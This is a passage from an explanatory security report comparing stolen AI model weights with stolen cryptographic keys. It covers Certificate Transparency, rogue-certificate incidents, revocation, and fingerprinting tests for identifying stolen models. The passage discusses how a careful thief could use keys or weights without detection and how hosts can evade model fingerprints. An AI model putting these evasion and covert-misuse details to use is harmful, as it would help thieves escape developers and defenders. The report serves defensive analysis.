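Thiergart and colleagues would nevertheless put training, research and everything else that needs direct access to the weights inside the sealed cluster. Experiments that don't need the weights would run outside. A model inside the cluster could, for instance, plan an experiment and send the plan to less capable models outside to carry out. Training across several sites might become impossible, because the draft forbids network links between clusters and requires large transfers to travel on encrypted disks. The draft mentions a speculative alternative, which is to exchange updates by courier once a day.

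Training produces readable copies of the weights before the developer encrypts them for its public service, so protecting only that service leaves thieves an easier target. To prevent this, the developer has to destroy those copies or train the model inside the protected hardware from the start. The SL5 draft is meant mainly for a company whose models do most of its AI research. Such a company could seal its cluster more tightly than a chatbot provider can, because it would need to release research results but not millions of answers to customers.

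## Visible and silent misuse after a theft

If an intruder copies the weights despite all these barriers, the developer needs to find out. Owners of signing keys have often learned of a theft from the forgeries. Chrome rejected a rogue certificate for Google when a user in Iran encountered it, and an alert at the State Department led Microsoft to Storm-0558's forged tokens. A thief can use stolen weights without the developer seeing any such evidence, and the same is true of some keys that aren't used for signing.

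### Why a forged signature leaves evidence

A forged signature is useful only if a relying party checks it, so the thief has to send it to one. This puts evidence on a machine the thief does not control. The machine's owner can save the signature, compare it with what the real key holder signed, and report it. Because anyone can verify which key made a signature, one saved forgery can prove that somebody misused the key, provided the key holder has a reliable record of its own signatures.

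Most relying parties have no reason to look, however, so malware signed with stolen keys can circulate unnoticed for weeks. A website's owner is the person most likely to object to a rogue certificate for the site, but doesn't see the victim's connection to the impostor's site. The DigiNotar breach prompted browser makers and CAs to address this problem by creating public logs of certificates.

### How Certificate Transparency works

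The system's name is Certificate Transparency. When a shop orders a certificate for its website, the process runs as follows:

1. The CA checks that the shop controls the web address and prepares a precertificate. This has the same contents as the final certificate, plus a field that makes browsers reject it.
2. The CA sends the precertificate to several public logs. Each log immediately returns a signed and dated receipt, which promises to add the entry within a set time, usually 24 hours.
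3. The CA puts the receipts into the final certificate, signs it and sends it to the shop. The precertificate is necessary because a log has to see the contents before the CA can include the log's receipt.
4. A visitor's browser checks the receipts along with the chain of signatures. Chrome demands two receipts for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and three for a longer one, from at least two different log operators.
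5. Monitoring services read the logs and alert the shop when a certificate for its address appears.

A log operator can add entries but cannot secretly remove or change them. Suppose a log holds four certificates, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each one, hashes the results in pairs (A with B, C with D), hashes the two new results together, and signs the final hash. If the operator later removed B, the final hash would not match the one monitors had saved. To prove that A is in the log, the operator supplies only the hash of B and the hash of the C–D pair. For a log with a billion entries, this proof takes about 30 hashes.

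A thief who has stolen a CA's key can therefore either log a rogue certificate, where the site's owner can see it within about a day, or leave it unlogged and have Chrome reject it. To forge the receipts as well, the thief would have to steal signing keys from two log operators. One gap is that a copy of Chrome stops demanding receipts after 70 days without security updates or a new list of logs.

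The receipts also show when a certificate was made. A thief with a CA's key can backdate a certificate but not a log's receipt. When Chrome's managers lost confidence in eMudhra's remaining root certificate, the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) based the cut-off on the date of a certificate's earliest receipt.

### One certificate caught and twelve missed

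On 14 September 2015, a certificate authority (CA) owned by the security company Symantec issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Four days later, Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) announced in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found it in the logs. Since January, Chrome had required extended validation (EV) certificates like this one to be logged. In 2011, by contrast, DigiNotar's rogue certificate for Google existed for seven weeks before a user complained.

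Logging helped Cloudflare, an American internet company, much more slowly. Cloudflare runs a public DNS service at the address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian CA called Fina issued 12 certificates for that address without permission. All 12 were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, after outsiders had noticed them. Its staff misfiled two private warnings but reacted to a public one that Zhang had posted to a Mozilla mailing list (*Incident Report*, 2025). Three of the certificates were still valid then.

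Cloudflare runs its own log and offers its customers a monitoring service. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) admits three failures. The monitoring did not raise alerts for certificates that cover IP addresses. It also produced too many alerts for staff to read, so Cloudflare had not turned it on for all its own domains.

Fina said the certificates were for internal tests and that it had destroyed the keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse, but it would probably not have seen any if an attacker had intercepted traffic between a user and its servers. Microsoft trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not. Cloudflare called the discovery lucky because most programs that look up addresses don't require log receipts, so an attacker could have used an unlogged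 certificate against those that trusted Fina.

### Three careful thieves

Suppose one thief steals a certificate authority's signing key, another steals a set of SIM keys, and a third steals a model's weights. Each is willing to give up some of the benefit of the theft to avoid discovery.

The thief with the CA's key targets one person whose software does not require receipts, and intercepts that person's connection to a single service. The service's owner sees nothing unusual, and the victim's device probably doesn't save the forged certificate, so the attack could go on for a long time. But the thief has to present the certificate at every new connection, and one curious engineer at the victim's employer could save a copy and expose the theft.

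A thief with the SIM keys can record phone calls with an antenna and decrypt them elsewhere. The thief sends nothing to the phone or the network, so even a perfect log at the operator would not show the eavesdropping. Gemalto did not learn that British and American agencies had targeted it until reporters called, about five years later.

A thief who has the weights can run the model on ordinary servers with no outside connection. The developer then receives no data from those servers, and its own copy works as before.

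Misuse of the SIM keys is therefore as silent as misuse of the weights. Misuse is silent when the thief can use the secret without presenting anything to another party, as with decryption keys and model weights. Signing keys and SecurID seeds are useful only when someone else accepts a signature or a code.

The same secret can also be misused either visibly or silently. A thief could use a SIM key to connect a phone to the network as the victim, but would have to answer the network's challenge, and the operator might notice one subscriber in two places. Similarly, a thief could use stolen weights to run a public chatbot, which the developer could test as a customer.

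A stolen signing key is useful only if the thief presents signatures made with it to others. Someone who steals model weights and keeps their use hidden gives up the income from selling access, but can still use the model for research, analysing intelligence or finding software flaws. A state that wanted the model for those purposes loses very little by staying hidden.

### What could expose stolen weights in use

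Public use has exposed unauthorised copies before. In 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was a company's internal model, which the company had shared privately under early access. In the same year, the makers of Llama3-V withdrew it after outsiders showed that it was derived, without credit, from another team's published model.

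Demand for computing is a weaker clue. The DeepSeek-style model runs on 16 accelerators, and a purchase of that size would attract no attention. A thief who wanted thousands of copies would need tens of thousands of accelerators. That many might stand out in a country with no AI industry, but China's AI companies already run large clusters for their own models. An outsider can't tell from a data centre's power consumption whose weights it is running.

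A rival laboratory's sudden progress would raise suspicion too, but it could come from distillation or the laboratory's own research. Better evidence would have to come from inside, such as from a defector, an intercepted message or a leak like Snowden's. A government that obtained such evidence might keep it secret for years, even from the developer, to protect the source.

### Fingerprints that survive further training

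A model fingerprint is a feature that lets a developer show that a suspect model derives from its own. The evidence has to be in the weights. Ordinary text watermarks do not work for this because the developer's servers add them while the model is choosing its words. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that a thief who runs the weights with other software leaves that step out.

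Kuditipudi's team found such evidence in the order of the training data. A language model memorizes texts from late in its training slightly better than earlier ones. If the developer shuffled the texts at random and recorded their order, it can measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each text in a sample and check whether later texts score higher. An unrelated model would show this pattern only by chance, and the developer can calculate that chance exactly. The test also revealed that a model popular with researchers had evidently been trained on a different version of its dataset than its makers stated.

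The pattern is faint but lasts through a lot of further training. In one model it was still detectable after another 544 billion tokens of text, with odds of less than one in ten billion that it was a coincidence. In another it was detectable after 2.3 trillion tokens, with odds of less than one in 10,000. The second test required running 256 million tokens through the suspect model. That would cost only $256 at a dollar per million tokens, but the service's owner might well notice so many odd requests.

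Another fingerprint comes from the random weights a model has before training. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, found that these weights give the model slight preferences that remain after training. Their test feeds random input to two models and checks whether the same internal numbers tend to be high in both. It linked CodeLlama to Llama 2, the model it came from, after 500 billion tokens of further training, while two of four older methods failed to detect the link. The result had a one in 500 chance of being a coincidence, which is thin evidence for accusing a government of theft. The largest models in the study had seven billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

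This test helps when the suspect says it only distilled the model. Li's team trained models on the same texts in the same order but from different random starting numbers, and the models' fingerprints did not match. An imitator who trains a new model from scratch also starts with different numbers, so a match suggests that somebody copied the weights.

*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the weights themselves. For each table of weights, the method computes the eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the table stretches its input in different directions, and summarises how quickly the largest ones decrease. Multiplying a whole table by a constant changes all the eigenvalues by the same factor and leaves this rate unchanged, so a thief can't disguise a model that way. The resulting signature was almost the same for Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3,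 which another team made by training Llama 3.1 further, but clearly different for Llama 2.

A developer can also plant a fingerprint by training the model to favour certain words on one subject or in one language, such as French. A secret key determines which quarter of the vocabulary counts as "green" at each point in the text, and the model learns to choose green text tokens more often. In a sample of 1,200 tokens, about 300 would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of 15. If the suspect model produces 375, the count is five standard deviations above that average, which would happen by chance less than once in three million samples.

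An earlier version of this method did more harm than its inventors reported. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, repeated it on a version of Llama 3.1. Accuracy on French tests fell only from 64% to 61%, but another language model's rating of its French stories fell from 7.76 to 3.73. They improved the method by favouring green tokens only when the model already scores them nearly as high as its first choice. This weakens the signal in each answer, so the developer has to collect more of them. But at a given quality of writing, the new version was easier to detect, even after fine-tuning and compression. However, a model trained on the original model's French answers might also learn the watermark, so a planted watermark may not distinguish theft from distillation.

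*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) plants a string of bits that identifies the owner. Nearly all the bits survived fine-tuning on three common sets of instructions, and at least 96% survived compression. That kind of fine-tuning uses very little text compared with the trillions of tokens in Kuditipudi's test, and it wasn't an attempt to remove the fingerprint. Nasery and colleagues showed that a determined host can evade 65% to 100% of the checks in ten fingerprinting schemes while keeping the model useful.

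### A state that keeps the model to itself

Tests that require sending prompts to the suspect model fail against a state that uses it only internally, because the developer has no access to it. This rules out the planted fingerprints and the main version of Kuditipudi's test, however well they survive further training. The tests by Li's and Zhang's teams also fail unless an agent or defector smuggles out a copy of the weights, or at least records the model's internal numbers. With such a copy, these tests would be useful only for confirming an existing suspicion.

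Some of the stolen model's output may still reach outsiders, for example as propaganda or in malware that the model helped to write. Kuditipudi and colleagues have a second test for cases where the developer has only a text. The developer repeats the last part of the training several times, with the data in a different order each time, then checks whether the original model finds the text more probable than the retrained versions do. With an unmodified model of seven billion parameters, 640 tokens of text were typically enough for a result that would occur by chance about one time in 700. But in experiments on tiny models, the test stopped working once the model had been fine-tuned on 1% as many documents as in its original training. The texts tested were also ordinary prose, so it is unclear whether the test would work on code. A developer would still have to guess which texts to check,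 and a new alloy or a battle plan designed with the model's help would carry no detectable trace of it.

The developer has to rely on intelligence sources and its own records to detect a theft by a careful state. The thief can hide everything that happens after the copying, but the copying usually has to happen on machines that the developer or its cloud host controls. Limits on outgoing data give the developer more time to notice the copying.

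## Revocation and rotation, and why stolen weights cannot be recalled

An owner who discovers that a thief has copied a signing key can make the copy worthless without finding it. The key is useful only because browsers, mail servers and other relying parties accept its signatures, and they can stop doing so. But it is hard to notify all of them, and some have no way to act on the notice.

### Lists, status checks and root removal

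The oldest method is the CA's signed revocation list. A browser can download it and look up a website's certificate, but the list can get long. After the Heartbleed bug of 2014, Cloudflare replaced its customers' certificates all at once, and one CA's list grew from 22 kilobytes to 4.7 megabytes.

In an online status check, the browser asks the CA whether a single certificate has been revoked, as browsers asked DigiNotar's server about the rogue Google certificate. The checks reveal to the CA which sites people visit. They are also easy to defeat, because most browsers let the user through if no answer arrives. Otherwise, a fault at the CA would make all its customers' sites unreachable. An impostor who controls the victim's connection can therefore block the query and keep using a revoked certificate. Chrome gave up routine online checks in 2012, and Let's Encrypt switched off its status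 service in August 2025.

Browser makers now collect revocations themselves and send them to their users. This worked well in October 2026, after a researcher reported eMudhra's eight weak CA keys. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that Chrome's list blocked the keys rather than individual certificates, and took effect without an update or a restart. Each key had two certificates, one from eMudhra and one from Sectigo, another CA, so blocking only eMudhra's certificates would have left the others working. Google received the report at 18:05 UTC on 17 October. It sent out the block that evening, and Mozilla followed within hours, according to *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026).

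A browser maker can also remove a root key from its built-in list, as Mozilla did with DigiNotar's. This ends the browser's trust in every certificate below the root, including those of honest customers. When Mozilla and Google decided to remove one of eMudhra's roots, the company estimated that customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates, according to *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (Markovic, 2026).

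### Software that does not check

Other software besides browsers also relies on certificates. Helme points out that curl, Python, Java and most other tools that make secure connections trust a file of CA certificates on the computer. By default they check neither revocations nor the public certificate logs. Some of them download and install other software, so an attacker with a forged certificate could get malicious code onto the machine.

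eMudhra and Sectigo both revoked the certificates, but that made no difference to these tools. Somebody had to update the file or the program. Jackson (2026), in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, gives the example of Apple's computers. macOS blocked the weak keys, but the copy of curl that comes with it used a separate file that Apple had not yet changed.

The Go programming language team had a similar problem on Linux, which has no uniform way to check revocations. Their *Our Response To The eMudhra Key Disclosure Incident* describes how they wrote the block into Go's own code and released it about seven and a half hours after hearing of the weak keys. But a program built with an older version of Go kept the old code until its developer rebuilt it.

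Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) measured how much software was still exposed. According to Antipov's *HTTPS подделали за считаные минуты. Тысячи устройств продолжают верить фальшивым сертификатам* (2026), Cloudflare tested visitors' software about 50 million times through its bot-screening pages. Up-to-date browsers mostly rejected the weak keys, but the browser component that Android apps use to show web pages accepted them in 30 to 40% of tests, and automated traffic from large networks did so in more than half. Bots made up a far larger share of the sample than of the internet as a whole, so these percentages do not apply to ordinary users. Progress slowed after the first days.

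In one week, Cloudflare saw about 22,000 attempted connections that used certificates from the weak keys. About two-thirds went to test sites, and only about 160 involved certificates in other people's names. Cloudflare found no sign of interception, though an attack on a few chosen people would be hard to see in such data.

### Shorter certificate lifetimes

A short-lived certificate limits the damage from a stolen key even if nobody hears about the theft. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum adopted Apple's proposal to shorten the maximum life of website certificates in stages. The maximum fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and it will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 47 days on 15 March 2029. Let's Encrypt already offers certificates that last about six days.

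If someone steals a website's key at a random moment, its certificate has on average half its life left. That is 199 days under the old maximum lifetime and about 24 under the new one. The site must also change its key when it renews the certificate, because otherwise the thief's copy will work with the new certificate too.

The timetable does not apply to the CAs' own certificates, which last for years, and a thief with a CA's key can sign new website certificates when the old ones expire. Expiry also works only if the relying party checks the date. Microsoft's mail system accepted Storm-0558's key two years after the key's certificate expired.

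Short certificate lifetimes suit websites, which can renew automatically, but not programs, because people expect to install a printer driver years after the publisher signed it. A CA can therefore revoke a code-signing certificate from a chosen date, so that programs signed earlier keep working. Adobe chose 10 July 2012, two weeks before the first known malicious signature. The owner has to know when the misuse began, because a date that is too late leaves some malware valid and one that is too early stops legitimate software from working.

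Exceptions for old software can also keep an expired key useful. In 2022 hackers leaked two of NVIDIA's old code-signing keys, whose certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018. Windows still loaded drivers signed with them because it makes an exception for drivers with old certificates. Criminals soon used the keys to sign malware.

### Chrome's plan to drop P-256

Relying parties can stop trusting a whole type of key even if nobody has stolen one. On 3 December 2026, Google announced that Chrome plans to do this on 15 March 2027 with P-256 CA keys, which use a 256-bit elliptic curve. CAs and websites therefore have 102 days to prepare. CircleID's *Chrome Plans to End Trust in P-256 CA Keys in March 2027* explains that the rule covers the keys of CAs, not those of websites, so a site may need a new certificate even if its own key is RSA, and may not need one even if its own key is P-256.

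Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, found that 340 of the CA certificates Chrome trusts have P-256 keys. They belong to eight of the 43 companies in Chrome's programme, and about 23% of all unexpired web certificates depend on them (about 25% by Chrome's own figure). Nearly all of these web certificates will expire before the deadline, so most sites will get a suitable replacement at their next renewal.

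The certificate authorities (CAs) have more to do. Google's CA, which issued about two-thirds of the affected certificates, has temporarily stopped issuing elliptic-curve certificates while it sets up new intermediate certificates with larger keys.

The announcement came a day after the NSA warned about the weaknesses that AI companies had found. The NSA and two other US government bodies said in a joint statement that the weaknesses did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

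Outside experts have tried to infer which methods are affected from the NSA's advice that operators look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, two of the larger ones. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) suspects 256-bit curves mainly because of this advice. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and large RSA keys. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm from each broad family, so it may leave out a sound one.

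Two days later, Hurst thought that Chrome's plan supported Valsorda's reading. That seems right, since Google would be unlikely to impose so much work on its own CA without a strong reason, especially at a time of year when many companies avoid changes. But the evidence is circumstantial. Google describes the plan as an interim step towards post-quantum cryptography, and has not said that P-256 is broken.

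The plan shows what relying parties can do. One browser maker can make every P-256 key held by a public CA useless for attacking its users, including keys that someone has stolen or computed without anyone noticing. It can't do the same for other software, and the rule exempts private CAs that organisations have added to Chrome.

### How long recovery took

| Case | When the owner learned of the problem | When acceptance ended | Time taken |
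|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | 19 July | 29 August for the Google certificate, September for the whole CA | 41 days for the Google certificate |
| RSA SecurID, 2011 | March | From June, as customers received new fobs | About three months before RSA offered replacements |
| Microsoft, 2023 | 16 June | 27 June for enterprise mail, 3 July for all uses | 11 to 17 days |
| eMudhra, 2026 | 17 October | 17 to 20 October in the main browsers and operating systems | Hours to three days, with other software still unprotected at the end of the month |

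Much of the difference comes from who had to act and how soon they were told. Microsoft ran both the login system and the mail servers, so it could block the key without outside help once it understood the attack. RSA had to manufacture and ship millions of devices. The eMudhra researcher told the company and the browser makers on the same day, whereas DigiNotar told nobody for six weeks.

The times would be much longer if they started when the secret became available to an attacker. For about 18 months before the report, anyone could have computed eMudhra's keys, and Storm-0558 may have had Microsoft's key for two years.

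### Keys that nobody could revoke

Some keys are as hard to recall as weights. Intel developed HDCP to encrypt the picture on its way from a disc player to a television so that people can't record it. Every device has a public ID and a set of secret keys. If someone extracts a device's keys, the licensing company can add that device's ID to a blacklist that comes with new discs, and players will then stop sending the device a picture.

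In September 2010 someone anonymously published the master key, a table of secret numbers with 40 rows and 40 columns, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine. Each device has an ID of 40 binary digits, 20 of them ones. The licensing company makes a player's keys by adding up the 20 rows that the player's ID selects, and a television's keys by adding up the 20 columns that the television's ID selects. When the two devices connect, each uses its own keys and the other's ID to compute the sum of the 400 numbers where those rows and columns cross, so both get the same secret without sending it over the cable.

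Anyone with the table can do this for an invented device. There are about 138 billion valid IDs, so a cheat whose ID is blacklisted can pick another. The licensing company could have stopped this only by making players reject every ID, which would also have cut off all legitimate televisions. The industry introduced a new version with different cryptography for newer equipment, but old devices kept using the old version.

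Anyone with the keys from about 40 devices could compute the table, as cryptographers had warned in 2001, so nobody needed to break into the licensing company to get it.

In 2023 a ransomware gang published files stolen from the computer maker MSI. The security firm Binarly found among them the private keys for Intel Boot Guard on 116 MSI products. Boot Guard makes a computer check the signature on its first start-up software before running it. The manufacturer burns a hash of the matching public key into the computer's chips, using tiny fuses that nobody can reset. Software updates can't change which key those chips accept, so an owner who wants a new key has to replace the hardware.

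An attacker still has to get altered start-up software onto an MSI computer, for instance by first gaining administrator rights or physical access, so the leak alone did not let strangers take over these machines across the internet. But once installed, the malware would survive a reinstallation of Windows and pass the check meant to stop it.

Relying parties could not stop accepting either key without shutting out honest users or replacing equipment, so a secret is not revocable just because it is a key. The NSA has warned of the same difficulty with whole algorithms, because some equipment has its cryptography built in for its entire working life (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

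Revoking a key also does not take back data a thief has already read. After Microsoft blocked the stolen key, Storm-0558 still had the State Department's e-mails. Revocation does not protect encrypted data that someone has recorded and may be able to decrypt later. In a press release quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the NSA says adversaries are already collecting such data.

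Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now. They now plan to do it in the first half of 2027, but this will not protect any encrypted weights that a spy has already recorded in transit.

### Weights have no relying party

Stolen weights are more like the State Department's e-mails than Microsoft's key, because the thief can use them without anyone else having to accept anything. The developer can retire the model and change every password and key, but the stolen copy will work as well as before.

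A thief who offers the model as a public service depends on other people, so the developer can ask a court to order the hosting company to shut the service down, or persuade customers and payment companies to avoid it. These steps may end the service, but the thief still has the weights and can use them privately. If the thief has posted the weights for anyone to download, removing the original page will not delete the copies people have already made.

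### Partial substitutes for revocation

If a courier loses a disk that holds an encrypted backup of the weights, and the finder has no key, the developer can destroy the key so that nobody can steal it later and unlock the disk. The developer first encrypts its remaining copies of the weights with a new key, then erases the old key everywhere, including backups of the key and any shares of it that staff hold. This is easier if each backup of the weights has its own key, because the developer can destroy one key without re-encrypting the other backups.

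This is the closest equivalent to revoking a signing key, since it disables a copy that the developer can't reach. But it works only if the thief hasn't yet obtained the key or the readable weights. An intruder who copies weights from the memory of a running server doesn't need the key. The measure could also fail if the developer once sent the key to a data centre under weak encryption and someone recorded the message.

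**Binding weights to hardware.** A developer whose key service releases the decryption key only to approved machines can also require those machines to renew their permission daily. Each machine then acts as a kind of relying party. If someone carries off a server, or a partner's contract ends, the developer refuses the next renewal and the machine stops running the model. Copies that the developer has lost track of also stop working unless someone renews them.

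Revocation works only on machines that enforce it. A thief who extracts the readable weights can run them on ordinary accelerators. To recall that copy, the makers of all suitable chips would have to build in a check for stolen models. A simple check, such as a blacklist of file hashes, would fail as soon as the thief changed one weight slightly. Manufacturers would also have to get the check right the first time in any part they could not update, and the MSI leak showed the risk of relying on keys that nobody can replace.

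**Restricting computing power.** Governments can limit exports of AI chips, and cloud companies can refuse suspicious customers. These measures do not disable the stolen model, but they limit how many copies the thief can run. A thief with 160 accelerators could run only ten copies of the DeepSeek-style model, so the thief could not serve as many customers as the developer and would take longer over any project that needs many copies working in parallel. Ten copies may still be plenty for analysing stolen documents or looking for flaws in one company's software.

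Such limits would be most effective against criminals and small states that have to rent their hardware. But a cloud company can't easily tell which model a customer is running, and confidential computing makes this harder because it hides a thief's weights from the host just as it hides a developer's. Export limits do little against a state that already has large data centres, since the chips it bought earlier keep working.

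**Releasing better models.** A stolen model loses commercial value as the developer releases better ones. GPT-4 was among the best models in the world in 2023, but anyone can now download better ones for free, so someone who stole it then would have little left to sell. This loss of value takes months or years, however, whereas a replaced signing key can become useless within hours. In that time the thief can earn money with the copy, train it further, or use it to help build a better model. Each release also gives thieves another model to steal.

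How well this works depends on what the thief wants the model for. If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can use a stronger successor to help companies find and repair the same flaws first, which makes the stolen copy less dangerous to everyone who installs the repairs. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon will still be able to do so after the developer releases better ones, and defenders would have to rely on vaccines, disease surveillance and control over laboratory materials.
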